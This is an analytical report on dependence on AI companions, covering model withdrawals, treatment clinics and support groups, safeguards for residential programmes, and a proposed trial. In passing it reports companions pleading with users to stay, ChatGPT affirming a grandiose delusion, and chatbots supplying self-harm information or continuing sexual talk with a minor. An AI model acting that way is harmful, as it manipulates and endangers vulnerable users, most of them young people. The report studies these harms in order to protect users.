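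It isn't clear how many minors the new rule stopped. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes the company's enforcement of age limits as weak, with young people easily able to sign up using a false age. A teenager who did so would have kept the companion but lost any protection the company gave to minors. Others may have moved to apps with fewer safeguards. Nobody has published a count of either group, or shown whether the teenagers who stopped slept more, saw more of their friends or felt worse.

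### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which many people used in ChatGPT, when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

Lai studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business. For people like that, the decision took away both a companion and a work tool. Many also objected to having no choice, whatever they thought of GPT-5.

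Other complaints had nothing to do with attachment. In the Japanese and English comments that *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examines, one user described crying all morning over a lost bond, while another complained only that the new version was worse at reasoning.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Activity peaked around the final retirement in February, although users had had two weeks' notice. The notice clearly didn't reconcile the protesters to the loss, but the peak doesn't show that notice is useless, because the first removal lasted only days, while the second was permanent and the protesters were organised by then.

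Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said nothing else could replace it. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another model. Wu concludes that users were questioning whether the model could be replaced at all. That may be true of the people posting, but anyone who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep using a hashtag about saving the old one, so the 2.3% can't show where most users went.

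It is also unclear how much colder the newer models were. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) noted in March that no published study had yet measured the claims behind the protest. Part of the change may have been deliberate. According to Wu, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A dependent user might well feel that a friend had turned cold. In a second experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, users expected to mourn only slightly more after an update that made their companion better with language than after no change (21 against 14). The change in how the companion treated them seems to have mattered much more than its being new.

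Both studies of the hashtag count posts, so they don't show how many people became depressed, lost sleep or turned to friends instead. The most active protesters also have a large influence on the results. Accounts in Wu's study, for example, averaged ten posts each.

### Users who were glad to stop

Some people did better after a companion became less available or less appealing. Teenagers expressed anger or sadness about changes to Character.AI in 22 of the 318 posts, but in 17 they said that the stricter filters had led them to stop using it. One of them had once spent more than ten hours a day on the app and lost interest after the company added restrictions. A teenager who had just lost several favourite characters had mixed feelings, calling the dependence very unhealthy but saying that losing them still hurt.

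Another 18 posts described using the app less after making friends, finding a partner or getting busy with something else. Several of these teenagers had started seeing people again and no longer felt much need for the bots, without really deciding to quit. The filters, by contrast, drove teenagers away without meeting the needs that had brought them to the app, as Namvarpour and colleagues point out, so a lonely teenager who quit because the bots had become boring would still be lonely.

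Bad experiences with a chatbot can also push people to leave. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) describes a socially isolated user who had been dependent on AI for about a year when a chatbot produced something so upsetting that the user felt intense guilt and shame. The user saw this as a possible reason to stop for good.

These are all users' own accounts, some written only days after stopping. Fifteen of the 318 posts described a relapse, and some of the teenagers who announced that they had quit may have been back within a month. Still, the accounts show that losing a companion isn't always a disaster, even for someone who used it all day.

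### Legal limits on access

Governments have more experience restricting games. In November 2011, South Korea began barring under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Teenagers could get around the ban by using a parent's identity, and it didn't cover mobile games, which became popular while it was in force. The government announced in August 2021 that it would abolish the ban.

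China went further, limiting minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days in 2019, then to one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, in 2021. In a 2023 study in Nature Human Behaviour, David Zendle and colleagues examined the 2019 limits using records of more than seven billion hours of play. They found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. The records didn't identify players' ages, so data from adults, who weren't subject to the limits, could have hidden a fall among minors. But if children had made up a large share of heavy players and the limits had ended most of their heavy play, the records should have shown a drop.

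An hourly limit on AI companions wouldn't change what happens during the permitted hour, when a companion could still beg its user to stay.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that dealt with the relationship more directly. They called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and for a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship. Providers would have to make it easy to exit and not obstruct users who wanted to leave. They would also have to give notice before withdrawing a feature, and have a person take over a conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide. The exit rule addresses the pleading that Chen and Hiniker's participants described, and the notice rule addresses feature removals like Replika's.

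Replika's case also shows that a legal order can affect many people it wasn't meant to protect. The Italian authority was worried about children in Italy, but adults in other countries also stopped getting affectionate replies from their companions. The company chose this response, though a narrower change might have satisfied the regulator.

### When removal is likely to hurt, and when it can't wait

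Sudden removal seems most dangerous for someone who relies on a companion to get through distress and has nobody else to talk to. It's probably worse if the person had no say and doesn't know whether the companion is coming back. No study has tested all this directly, but it fits what users wrote and the results of the experiment on switching back. A boy who chats with cartoon characters out of boredom and sees his friends every day has much less to lose, and his parents can probably just delete the app.

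A closed program would make the loss harder for the first kind of teenager. On the day she lost the companion, she would also lose her home and easy contact with any friends. She would then have to confide in staff she had just met, who might also decide when she could leave.

Distress alone doesn't prove that a removal was a mistake. People also grieve after leaving a partner who treated them badly, and may be glad a year later that they left. The Replika data end after less than four weeks, and the studies of GPT-4o didn't follow individual users, so neither can show whether people later improved or got steadily worse. A program that takes away a companion therefore can't cite this research to say that the misery will pass.

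When nobody is in immediate danger, it makes sense to wait a few weeks before removing the companion, to find out what the teenager uses it for and help her find a person who can do some of the same things. One drawback of cutting down gradually is that each conversation may expose her to more pleas to stay. As with gaming, some teenagers may find it easier to quit outright, but researchers haven't compared the two approaches for AI companions.

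Waiting is much harder to justify when the conversations are causing the harm. The software developer who believed that her husband was secretly writing a chatbot's replies could find new support for that belief in every reply. Cutting down was only one part of her treatment, so it's impossible to tell from her recovery how much it helped, but letting her carry on as before while the medication took effect would have made little sense.

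The same applies when a chatbot encourages self-harm or helps someone plan it. Zhu and colleagues cite the case of Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old who died by suicide in June 2025 after a chatbot reportedly gave him information about a method. Nguyen and colleagues report that the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III has sued Character.AI's maker. She alleges that he became deeply attached to one of its characters, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from other activities before he died by suicide. Sexual conversations with a child are also a reason to act at once. One user in the larger Reddit study told a bot that they were underage, but it continued to use sexual language.

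In these cases the next conversation with the chatbot could be dangerous, and that risk outweighs the risk of grief. But when a suicidal teenager has just lost her only confidant, someone she trusts should stay with her while her family gets emergency psychiatric help. She also needs to keep some way of reaching her friends, so it's better to block the chatbot than to take away her phone.

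## What help do people dependent on AI get now?

Someone who wants to stop talking to a chatbot can join a free support group or pay about $1,000 a day for residential treatment. Most of the clinics started by treating gaming or other compulsions and later added AI dependence. Several of the support groups were formed specifically because of chatbots and are run by people whose own lives were harmed by one.

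### reSTART's months without a screen

reSTART opened in August 2009 in a six-bedroom house in the woods near Fall City, outside Seattle. Quinn (2009), in *Logging Off*, reported that it had treated four people by November. They gave up Facebook, Twitter and games for 45 days and had yoga, psychotherapy and chores instead. Most of its early clients were young men who couldn't stop playing online games, according to Crosscut's *Inside Redmond's rehab center for Internet addicts* (2013). Cosette Rae, one of the two founders, told Stoller that the clinic increasingly sees people hooked on chatbots, though Stoller doesn't report how many.

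Sarah Hill, who failed college over Character.AI, had other problems with technology too. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *The growing problem of 'tech addiction' spawns a new detox economy* that her parents gave her an iPad when she was six. By 21 she was so absorbed in virtual reality and video games that she had stopped seeing friends, showering and brushing her teeth. At college she stayed in her room with the chatbots on her phone and lied to her parents about failing her classes. After she confessed, her parents flew with her from Alabama to Seattle and enrolled her.

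Her case therefore can't show whether the clinic is good at treating AI dependence in particular. If she recovers, giving up virtual reality may have helped more than giving up Character.AI. She was also an adult and could legally leave. RtoR, a referral site, lists adolescents aged 13 to 18 among reSTART's clients, and a thirteen-year-old may not have that choice.

A stay begins with a detox, in which clients give up smartphones, games and the internet and spend 24 to 30 hours a week in therapy. It lasts up to 16 weeks, according to Fortune's *Inside the Seattle clinic that treats tech addiction like heroin* (2026). Older reports describe a second stage in shared housing. According to NPR's *When Playing Video Games Means Sitting on Life's Sidelines* (2013), clients moved after six weeks to a nearby apartment, where they lived with other former clients.

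That name wouldn't trouble someone attached to an AI companion, but the shared apartment might help them. Rae worries that chatbots could become "substitute attachment figures" for young people, and housemates can at least begin to fill that role instead.

The first weeks can be miserable. Chloe Mason, a 19-year-old client described in Nextgov's *The Rise of the Internet-Addiction Industry* (2015), was numb on the first day, very tired on the second, and then agitated for two weeks. Hill lay on her bed and cried. Mason was convinced she had gone through withdrawal. She may have been right, but both women had also just moved into a house full of strangers, which may have contributed to their distress.

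At the average price, the longest detox costs

$$16 \times 7 \times \$1{,}000 = \$112{,}000$$

which is more than twice the price of 90 days of wilderness therapy. Insurance sometimes contributes, but for associated disorders such as depression and anxiety. Two clients with equally bad chatbot habits could therefore pay very different amounts, depending on what else a doctor has diagnosed.

For that price, a reSTART client would get between 384 and 480 hours of therapy over 16 weeks, at least eleven times the maximum of 33 in the German trial of CBT for men living at home. Since most of the men treated in that trial were in remission by the end, reSTART would have to show what the extra 350 or more hours add. They may help, because its clients could well be worse off than men who were living at home and willing to attend weekly sessions.

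The detox has also become longer. It lasted 45 days in 2009, eight to 12 weeks in 2015 and up to 16 weeks in 2026. Staff may have found that 45 days wasn't enough, or clients may be arriving in a worse state. But each extra week brings in about $7,000, so longer stays alone don't show that clients need them.

There is little evidence on how well the treatment works. The founders published a small follow-up of clients around 2012, but it had no comparison group and predates Character.AI by a decade. Stoller reports no figures on how clients do after they leave. Hill told her the treatment was worth it, but Hill was still at the clinic and hadn't yet had to cope with carrying a phone.

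One clinic would be slow to gather good evidence. *Teen Social Media Addiction Pushes Families Toward Rehab*, an article on a commercial directory of treatment centres, gives reSTART's capacity as 16 clients. If each stayed for 16 weeks, the clinic could treat 52 people a year. It would need more than three years to treat 175 people, the size of one group in a trial like the one proposed for wilderness therapy, even if every client had come because of AI and agreed to take part.

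### Going back to a world full of chatbots

reSTART doesn't expect its clients to stay offline for life. Hilarie Cash, the other founder, told Crosscut in 2013 that they would always have the internet around them and had to make it less central to their lives. Rae made a similar point to Stoller 13 years later, saying that people in recovery must constantly refuse something they can never fully avoid.

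Newser's *Seattle's New Role Helping Hard-Core Tech Addicts*, a summary of a 2018 Associated Press story, describes clients in the group home using monitored smartphones limited to calls, texts, email and maps. They also commit to regular sleep, exercise and decent food, and give up games or whatever else caused their problem.

Such a phone would keep out a companion app, but the app's emails could still reach the client. A member of an online recovery forum complained of constantly receiving emails with messages from Character.AI characters, "like it knows I had an addiction." The client would have to delete the account or block the sender before leaving the clinic.

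The problem is harder when a client returns to college or work and needs an ordinary chatbot, because the one that helps with her essay can also comfort her at two in the morning. Someone could check her chat transcripts, but that would considerably reduce her privacy. Or she could decide in advance what she will and won't discuss with a chatbot and tell someone when she breaks the rule. Some support groups ask their members to do something similar.

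### Twelve steps, with a personal definition of sobriety

Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA) adapts the method of Alcoholics Anonymous to technology use. In its first year it had two phone meetings a week, a handful of regular participants and one in-person meeting in Bellevue, near Seattle. By November 2023 it had nearly 100 online meetings a week and 30 in person, with members from over 80 countries. ITAA's *2025 Announcements Archive* (2025) gives a total of nearly 150 meetings in September 2025 and "thousands" of members. These figures cover every kind of technology use, so they don't show how many people come because of AI.

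The fellowship's advice for such people is in Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous' *Recovering from AI Addiction*. It begins with ten questions, such as whether a person breaks their own limits on AI, hides how much they use it or neglects their hygiene because of it. Anyone who answers yes to "several" should consider getting support. That is too vague for a diagnosis, but ITAA isn't making one, and someone who joins by mistake has lost an hour or two. (A parent who used the same list to choose a $112,000 clinic would be taking a bigger risk.)

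Newcomers to ITAA try six meetings within a short time. Members phone one another every day, and each looks for a sponsor, a more experienced member who informally mentors them and takes them through the twelve steps. ITAA encourages members to use outside help too, including CBT and psychiatry. Little of this is specific to chatbots. One sentence of the AI advice refers to members' "impulsive buying dependence", presumably left over from a page about shopping.

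Members decide for themselves what to give up, with help from others who have been in recovery longer. Some abstain from chatbots and AI tools, while others use them only when their work requires it. Victoria Chen attended a meeting in a Harvard basement and noticed that people took out their devices as soon as it ended.

This flexibility is useful because the problem differs so much from one person to the next. A programmer who confides in a chatbot at night can stop doing that without quitting his job. But the flexibility also makes it easier for him to fool himself, because he can change his limits whenever he is about to break them. Agreeing on the limits with a sponsor makes that harder.

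ITAA calls the Alcoholics Anonymous model "proven", citing a systematic review by Stanford researchers. ITAA says the review found that Alcoholics Anonymous nearly always did better than other therapies at achieving continuous abstinence. This is impressive evidence about alcohol but much weaker evidence about AI, partly because abstinence from alcohol has a clear meaning, whereas two ITAA members with the same number of sober days may have given up quite different things. ITAA offers no figures on how its members with AI problems fare, and an anonymous fellowship that anyone can leave would find it hard to collect them.

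One member's progress gives some idea of what a 12-step program can achieve. Walker, a 19-year-old, joined at his parents' insistence after gaming ruined his first semester of college. According to WHYY's *‘Tech addicts’ seek solace in 12 steps and rehab*, he persuaded his mother to get rid of the home Wi-Fi but still relapsed every couple of months, often when he was tired, upset or very bored. He relied on his sponsor, Charlie, who had a home, a dog and friends, which Walker wanted too. He was failing by the standard of continuous abstinence, but a relapse every couple of months may be a large improvement on gaming all semester.

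The first of the twelve steps is to admit being "powerless over internet and technology". This may make members feel less in control, as the addiction label did for Instagram users in Anderson and Wood's study. The effect may be less serious for most people who go to a meeting, because they have probably already concluded that they can't stop alone, and they leave with phone numbers to call. A teenager whose parents made him go might come away with only the idea that he is powerless.

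Teenagers who join ITAA also risk unwanted sexual or romantic attention. ITAA has advised members who receive it to speak to someone they trust, and has said that anonymity does not excuse such behaviour. Daily phone calls with other members can help a lonely adult, but a fifteen-year-old who has just given up an AI boyfriend would be taking some of those calls with adult strangers, and her parents would want to know who they were.

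### Forums for quitting chatbots

People who don't want a sponsor or a Higher Power can join support forums on Reddit. Aspen Deguzman, then a teenager, started the forum Character AI Recovery in 2023 after staying up late talking to bots and forgetting about schoolwork. By mid-2025 it had more than 800 members, according to 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups*. Similar forums cover chatbots in general, and one has a weekly thread where members report how they are doing.

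The forums help people most when they think nobody else has the problem. Nathan, a high-school student, deleted Character.AI in 2023 after a sleepover where he wished he could slip away from his friends to talk to the characters. He looked on Reddit for others like him, but other users then criticized people who announced they were quitting, and he wondered whether he was imagining the problem. He later reinstalled the app, used it for a few months and deleted it again.

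Members share what has worked for them. David, a 40-year-old web developer who founded one of the smaller forums, was learning Japanese to stay away from chatbots. Deguzman played Roblox and other video games, which could be an improvement if it left time for sleep, though a clinic that treats gamers might be concerned.

Neither founder had recovered when they spoke to 404 Media. Deguzman was still trying to cut down gradually, and David could stay "clean" for a week or two before starting again. They understand the problem better than most therapists would, but they are volunteers, and a member who posts about wanting to die may get a reply from someone who is struggling too. It's also impossible to tell from the forums how often people succeed, because members may stop posting either because they quit and lost interest in the subject or because they went back to the app and felt ashamed.

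### The Human Line

The Human Line began among people whose conversations with chatbots had led to delusions or harmful attachment, and their families. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) puts its membership at around 200. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, helped found it. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about pi, and as the conversation continued he came to believe he had discovered mathematics that could break encryption. He contacted the American and Canadian authorities to warn them. He began to doubt the discovery when nobody answered, and gave up the belief after Google's Gemini replied that none of it was possible.

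Etienne Brisson, another founder, found very little help after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was hospitalised involuntarily for three weeks. He then searched Reddit for similar stories and wrote to about 25 people in a week. Around ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalisations. Because Brisson sought out such cases, the replies can't be used to estimate how common they are, but they show how serious a problem the volunteers had taken on.

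Members talk in text channels and weekly audio calls on Discord, a chat platform. At first they spent much of their time reviewing chatbot transcripts and learning how language models work. Now they mainly support one another. James, who had spent $900 on a computer to free what he thought was a sentient ChatGPT, values the group because people disagree with him and take time to answer. After months with a chatbot that affirmed everything, he had found conversations with any friction difficult.

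James was still trying to rescue the chatbot when he read about Brooks in The New York Times and recognised his own story. Reading such a story might work better than an argument with a relative, because Brooks had no wish to humiliate James and had believed something just as strange. James could take the article as a reason for doubt, but a person with a fixed delusion may explain away any such story.

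Relatives need something different from the group than people coming out of delusions do, and the two sometimes upset each other. Dex, a moderator whose wife said she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, finds it hardest when someone newly out of a delusion still speaks of their bot with reverence. He joined to learn how to reach his wife. He has since given up on that and they are divorcing, but he now helps other families. Relatives can also learn from these conversations how important and understood the person felt, and the person can hear what happened to families in which the user never stopped using the chatbot.

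Some of this help comes during emergencies. Futurism's *Reality Check* describes a mother who flew to her son's home and sat at the top of the stairs, texting suicide hotlines, while he screamed in the basement. Dex was texting her at the same time. A volunteer like Dex can keep a frightened mother company, but can't examine her son or decide whether he is safe. The moderators say the group doesn't replace professional care, and Brooks, who had suicidal thoughts after his delusion ended, is in therapy.

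NPR's report includes no figures on how many members recovered, relapsed or left. The group also connects willing members with journalists, and Brooks is suing OpenAI. Public testimony helped James, so there's a good case for it, but someone only weeks out of a delusion may later regret telling a reporter their story.

### What clinics advertise

Treatment companies now publish web pages for people worried about their use of AI, and what each offers tends to match what it already treats. The same man could plausibly be treated for love addiction at one centre and for trauma at another. Prescott House, which treats men for love addiction and intimacy disorders, presents AI girlfriends as a new route into those conditions in *When the Algorithm Loves You Back*. Windmill Wellness Ranch's *AI Addiction* offers "evidence-based treatment for both addiction and trauma". AMFM Treatment's *Emotional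 Dependence on AI* explains how people come to turn to a chatbot first when they are lonely, and why a chatbot can't replace mental health treatment.

A centre's treatment can be "evidence-based" for alcohol problems or depression without having been tested on people dependent on AI. A depressed man who talks to a chatbot all night may well need treatment for depression, but evidence that it relieves depression doesn't establish that it treats dependence on AI. The references under Windmill's page include papers on whether AI addiction is a new disorder and how problematic chatbot use develops, which are different questions from whether a stay at the ranch helps.

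*What Is AI Addiction?*, from the British rehab group UKAT, invites people whose relationship with AI has become unmanageable to get in touch. Yet one of the works it cites, the 2025 paper "People are not becoming 'AIholic'", questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound idea.

Massachusetts General Hospital runs a more modest program that follows the research more closely. It treats people aged 13 to 26 for gaming disorder, gambling disorder and overuse of digital technology, a category broad enough to include chatbots. Kyle Faust, a psychologist who trained at reSTART, leads it. Every patient is assessed first, then given CBT adapted to the problem. CBT has the best evidence of any treatment for gaming, so trying it with chatbot users is reasonable, though it may not help them.

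Many people will take the problem to an ordinary therapist instead, with mixed results. David told 404 Media that he had raised his chatbot use with his therapist a few years earlier, and that the therapist dismissed his concern. Others told the outlet they had turned to online groups after therapists failed to take them seriously. Therapists may be starting to take the problem more seriously, since many psychologists in the American Psychological Association's 2026 survey had already seen patients dependent on AI.

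A therapist who takes AI dependence seriously still has to find out what the patient gets from the chatbot. David compared it to a slot machine because he could keep regenerating a reply until he got one he really liked, and therapists already know how to work on habits like that with gamblers. Nathan felt that he was talking to a friend, so teaching him to resist the urge to chat wouldn't help much with missing that friend.

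## What should a program for AI dependence have to guarantee and prove?

Good trials of treatment for AI dependence would take years, but programs don't need the results to adopt basic protections. Governments and UN bodies have already written standards for children who live away from home. Most of these standards would suit a program for AI dependence, although many don't bind the private programs that parents choose.

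| What a program should guarantee | Why |
|---|---|
| An assessment by someone with no stake in admission | Programs and some referral services earn money when a child enrols |
| Treatment for depression or trauma, and care adapted to autism | Taking away a chatbot doesn't treat whatever made someone turn to it |
| Help at home first | It has better evidence, costs less and is easy to stop |
| The young person's own agreement | Someone who agreed to come can change her mind and leave |
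| Private contact with family and friends | Instructors in Chongqing read and rewrote letters home |
| A complaints route outside the program | It's hard to report a counsellor on that counsellor's phone |
| No punishment, and force only in an emergency | Teenagers have died while staff punished or restrained them |
| A prompt medical check for anyone who feels ill | Staff dismissed dying teenagers as fakers |
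| Support after the return home | The chatbot will still be there |

### What the chatbot supplies

An assessor has to find out why a young person relies on a chatbot, because the reason determines what help they need. A girl who talks to one because she has no friends at her new school needs people to talk to, while a boy who uses one to get through panic attacks needs another way to calm down before anyone takes the chatbot away.

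Dagnino and colleagues describe a study of adolescents that distinguished between using AI for escape, for social contact and entertainment, and for practical tasks. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* reports that mental health problems led to later AI dependence, partly through the escape and social motives, with no effect in the other direction. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that anxiety and depression in Chinese adolescents also predicted later dependence, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. All three probably describe the same study, so they shouldn't count as three confirmations.

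If the result holds up, treating a teenager's depression could do more to reduce her dependence on a chatbot than taking the chatbot away would. Dependence could still be harmful, though. The study looked for an average effect on mental health, and a teenager who sleeps four hours a night has a problem even if her depression score stays the same.

The assessor should also see the young person without her parents. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who reported more emotional abuse were more dependent on AI. The study measured everything at one time, so it can't show that abuse leads to dependence. But if a parent belittles a girl every evening, she is unlikely to say so in front of that parent, and family therapy that begins by asking her to give up the chatbot could make her life worse.

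An autistic teenager who prefers a chatbot because group conversation exhausts her will probably need individual sessions instead of group living.

In Utah, which has a large share of America's youth programs, the Legislature's *Congregate Care Amendments* (2025) require a residential or outdoor program to submit its admission criteria to the state licensing office and turn away children who don't meet them. The criteria can rest on diagnoses in the American psychiatric manual or on other characteristics that the office has set by rule. The manual doesn't include AI dependence, so a program that wanted to admit teenagers for chatbot use alone would probably have to persuade the office to recognise it first, which seems a sensible requirement.

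### Staying at home, or agreeing to leave it

The UN Human Rights Council's *Guidelines for the Alternative Care of Children* (2009) make removal from the family a last resort, for the shortest possible time. They were written mainly for orphaned, neglected and abandoned children, but they encourage authorities to apply them to camps, hospitals and boarding schools. Under the guidelines, when a parent asks a facility to take a child, the state should offer the family counselling and support, and the facility should admit the child only once those efforts are exhausted. If such support had existed, Zhang Xin might not have had to choose a training centre for her daughter after two years of going from hospital to hospital.

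The guidelines aren't binding, and a salesman could easily claim that a family has exhausted its options. A program should therefore have to record what the family tried, for how long, and why it didn't work.

A program should get the teenager's own consent, even if her parents have agreed. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (2019), which monitors the main treaty on children's rights, says doctors should get an adolescent's voluntary and informed consent to any treatment, whether or not a parent must also consent. To be informed, she would have to know how long she would stay, whom she could call and how she could leave. She should also be told that nobody has tested the program on people like her. The independent assessor should explain all this to her at home, because a signature given on arrival, after two strangers have driven her through the night, is little evidence that she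 agreed freely.

Guidance from WHO and the UN human rights office would go further. According to a summary by the Brazilian health foundation Fiocruz, it proposes laws that end all involuntary detention and forced treatment in mental health care, and suggests ways to handle difficult cases without them. Many psychiatrists would object that they could then not stop a suicidal patient from leaving. This disagreement matters less for AI dependence than it might seem, because a teenager in immediate danger needs emergency care whether or not she is dependent on AI.

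### Calls, complaints and force

Utah requires programs to arrange a weekly confidential voice call between each child and their family, according to the legal site Counsel Stack. Staff can't offer the call as a reward or withhold it as a punishment. The Utah Code's *Congregate care program regulation* (2025) lets them refuse it only if state law or a court order forbids the contact. A weekly call is far better than censored letters, but it can come too late. Deng Senshan and the boy at Trails Carolina both died within a day of arriving. A program for AI dependence could give each resident a phone without apps and let them call home or a friend every evening.

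The 2025 law adds a phone from which a child can call a state ombudsman (an independent official who handles complaints) at any time, out of anyone's hearing, and it forbids programs from retaliating. But a child who calls at night will reach a messaging system. According to the Utah Department of Health and Human Services' *Youth in care ombuds services*, the office is open on weekdays from eight to five, replies within three business days and passes allegations of abuse to another agency. It also asks people to contact it within nine months of an incident. A teenager who was too frightened to complain during a year-long stay could miss that deadline before she got home.

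The law's reporting rules are stricter. A program must tell both the parents and the licensing office about each "critical incident" within one business day. Critical incidents include restraint, self-harm, unreasonable delay of medical care, and most uses of force or deception to bring a child to the program. They also include a child's request for medical attention. Reporting such requests could have helped the boy in Arizona whose chest pain staff ignored for weeks. However, staff don't have to report a request that doesn't require "professional attention". Staff in Arizona misjudged how serious the boy's complaints were, so someone outside the program, such as a nurse on a phone line, should decide which complaints are serious.

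The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of Participation for the Use of Restraint or Seclusion* (2001) is a good model for rules on force. It forbids psychiatric residential facilities for people under 21 to restrain residents or shut them in alone for discipline, convenience or retaliation. Staff may use either measure only in an emergency and on the order of a doctor or another licensed practitioner. An order for a resident aged 9 to 17 can last at most two hours. A trained clinician must examine the resident in person within an hour, and trained staff must watch throughout. A seclusion room must give staff a full view of the resident, and a video camera isn't enough.

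That standard would have prohibited staff from leaving a panicking boy behind a closed door they couldn't see through. But the rule applies only to a particular kind of psychiatric facility, so a wilderness program that isn't one can ignore it. The two-hour limit isn't firm either, because staff can ask the practitioner for further instructions if the emergency continues. The regulation was also already in force during much of the period in which the Senate committee found facilities using restraint or seclusion daily. A program should therefore also publish how often it uses force, and inspectors should check the figures.

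### A fifteen-year-old who talks until three

Suppose Beth, who is 15, talks to an AI companion from ten at night until three in the morning and gets up at seven for school. She is often late, her grades have fallen, and she no longer answers her friends' messages.

Her four hours of sleep are a better reason to act than her five hours a night of chatbot use, which don't settle what she needs. Among the young adults Milton and colleagues surveyed, those who called themselves dependent used chatbots more often than the others but not in significantly longer sessions.

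A psychologist with no ties to any residential program sees Beth with her parents and then alone. She asks Beth what she uses the companion for, whether she has thought about suicide, and whether she believes anything strange about the companion. With Beth's permission, they look at a few conversations together. Suppose the psychologist finds that Beth is moderately depressed, lost her closest friend in the spring, and tells the companion about the loss every night. Beth is safe at home and has no plans to hurt herself.

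The first offer is weekly treatment for depression, some family sessions, and a plan to stop using the companion half an hour earlier each week. After eight weeks, Beth would finish at eleven instead of three and could sleep for eight hours. The plan cuts the latest hours because the companion does the most damage then. Meanwhile, her therapist helps her find someone else to talk to about her friend, perhaps an aunt, and they practise what to do if the companion begs her to stay. Beth can instead delete the app immediately, as long as someone is with her for the first few evenings.

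They review the plan every four weeks. If Beth is still awake until three after 12 weeks and has stopped going to school, she needs more help, but it can still be help at home. A therapist could visit several times a week, or she could spend her days at a clinic and her nights in her own bed. (Nobody has tested where that line should be. Twelve weeks is a little shorter than the German course of CBT for adult men.)

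A residential stay would make sense only if the psychologist could name something Beth needs that she can't get while sleeping at home, such as round-the-clock care for severe depression. Failing to cut down wouldn't be enough to justify one. If she started planning suicide, she would need emergency psychiatric care that day. Her parents should block the companion immediately if it encouraged self-harm or sent her sexual messages.

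American law has a procedure for approving residential stays, but only for children in foster care. The U.S. Code's *Additional case plan and case review system requirements* (2021) requires a clinician unconnected with the state agency or any placement to assess the child within 30 days of the start of the stay. States can get a waiver if they certify that their assessors will be objective. A court, or a body it approves, must accept or reject the placement within 60 days. A shortage of foster homes does not justify choosing an institution. Beth should be assessed before she enters a program, because 30 days into a stay is too late to discover that the program is dangerous.

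If Beth, her parents and the psychologist all agree, there's little need for a judge. If Beth refuses, only a court should be able to overrule her. She should have her own lawyer, and the court should consider the danger she is in, not how much she chats.

Beth should know before she goes when the stay will end, perhaps after four weeks. She can leave earlier if she withdraws her agreement. The psychologist has to approve any extension, because the program would be paid for the extra weeks. That decision shouldn't depend on how grateful or obedient Beth seems.

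Residential programs for foster children must also provide family-based support for at least six months after discharge, according to a guide from the Utah Courts. Beth's most important appointment would be in her first week back with an ordinary phone. Treatment can end once she has slept properly, attended school and seen friends for about three months, even if she still talks to the companion for half an hour on some evenings.

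### The missing trial

Beth's plan relies on a guess that cutting down gradually is kinder than stopping at once and works about as well. A trial could test this by randomly assigning half the teenagers to cut down over eight weeks and half to give up their companion on the first day. Both groups would live at home and get the same 12 weeks of family therapy and the same number of phone calls from staff, so that neither received more attention.

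The trial would recruit teenagers aged 13 to 17 whose use of AI companions displaces sleep, school or friends, and who agree to accept either plan. It should include those with depression or autism, because clinics will see many of them and earlier studies have often left them out. It would have to exclude anyone for whom a delay could be dangerous, such as a teenager with delusions about the chatbot, and refer them for immediate treatment.

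The gradual group could aim for 30 minutes a day. The American Psychiatric Association's *Need a Break from Social Media and AI Chatbots?* (2026) reports that young adults who cut social media to that level did nearly as well as those who stayed off it completely. But the participants had chosen to take a week's break, and a social media feed doesn't generate messages urging users to come back, as a chatbot might, so the finding is only a reason to test the target.

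Abstinence is harder to define, because a homework chatbot can also act as a companion. The abrupt group should therefore be allowed to use chatbots for schoolwork but not for companionship. Some teenagers will break this rule, but the researchers should still count them in their assigned group, because a good plan has to be one that teenagers can follow.

Time spent chatting would be a poor main outcome, since the abrupt group is told to stop chatting entirely. Dependence questionnaires aren't much better. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* found that students who scored as more dependent on AI were less likely to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, the opposite of what you would expect from an addiction. It suggests that the scale, which includes insecurity without AI and fear of being replaced, may partly identify students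 who are busy using AI for their work.

The main outcome could instead be how well a teenager manages everyday life, as rated by an interviewer who doesn't know which group she is in. Wrist monitors could record sleep, and schools could supply attendance figures. The researchers should also ask about depression, loneliness and time spent with other people. They should name the main outcome before they start, so that they can't later pick whichever measure looks best.

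They would measure all this at one, three, six and 12 months. A full year is long enough to see whether early misery passes, and it lets them compare each teenager with herself at the same point in the school year.

Staff should ask about harm every week for the first two months and count it in both groups. They should record suicide attempts, self-harm and emergency visits, as well as fights over phones and moves to apps with fewer safeguards. Zhu and colleagues describe a user who felt rejected and manipulated after an update made an AI companion distant, and staff should record grief like this too. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if one group is doing much worse.

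The number of teenagers depends on how large a difference the trial needs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

| True difference | Needed per group | Recruited per group, if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 79 |
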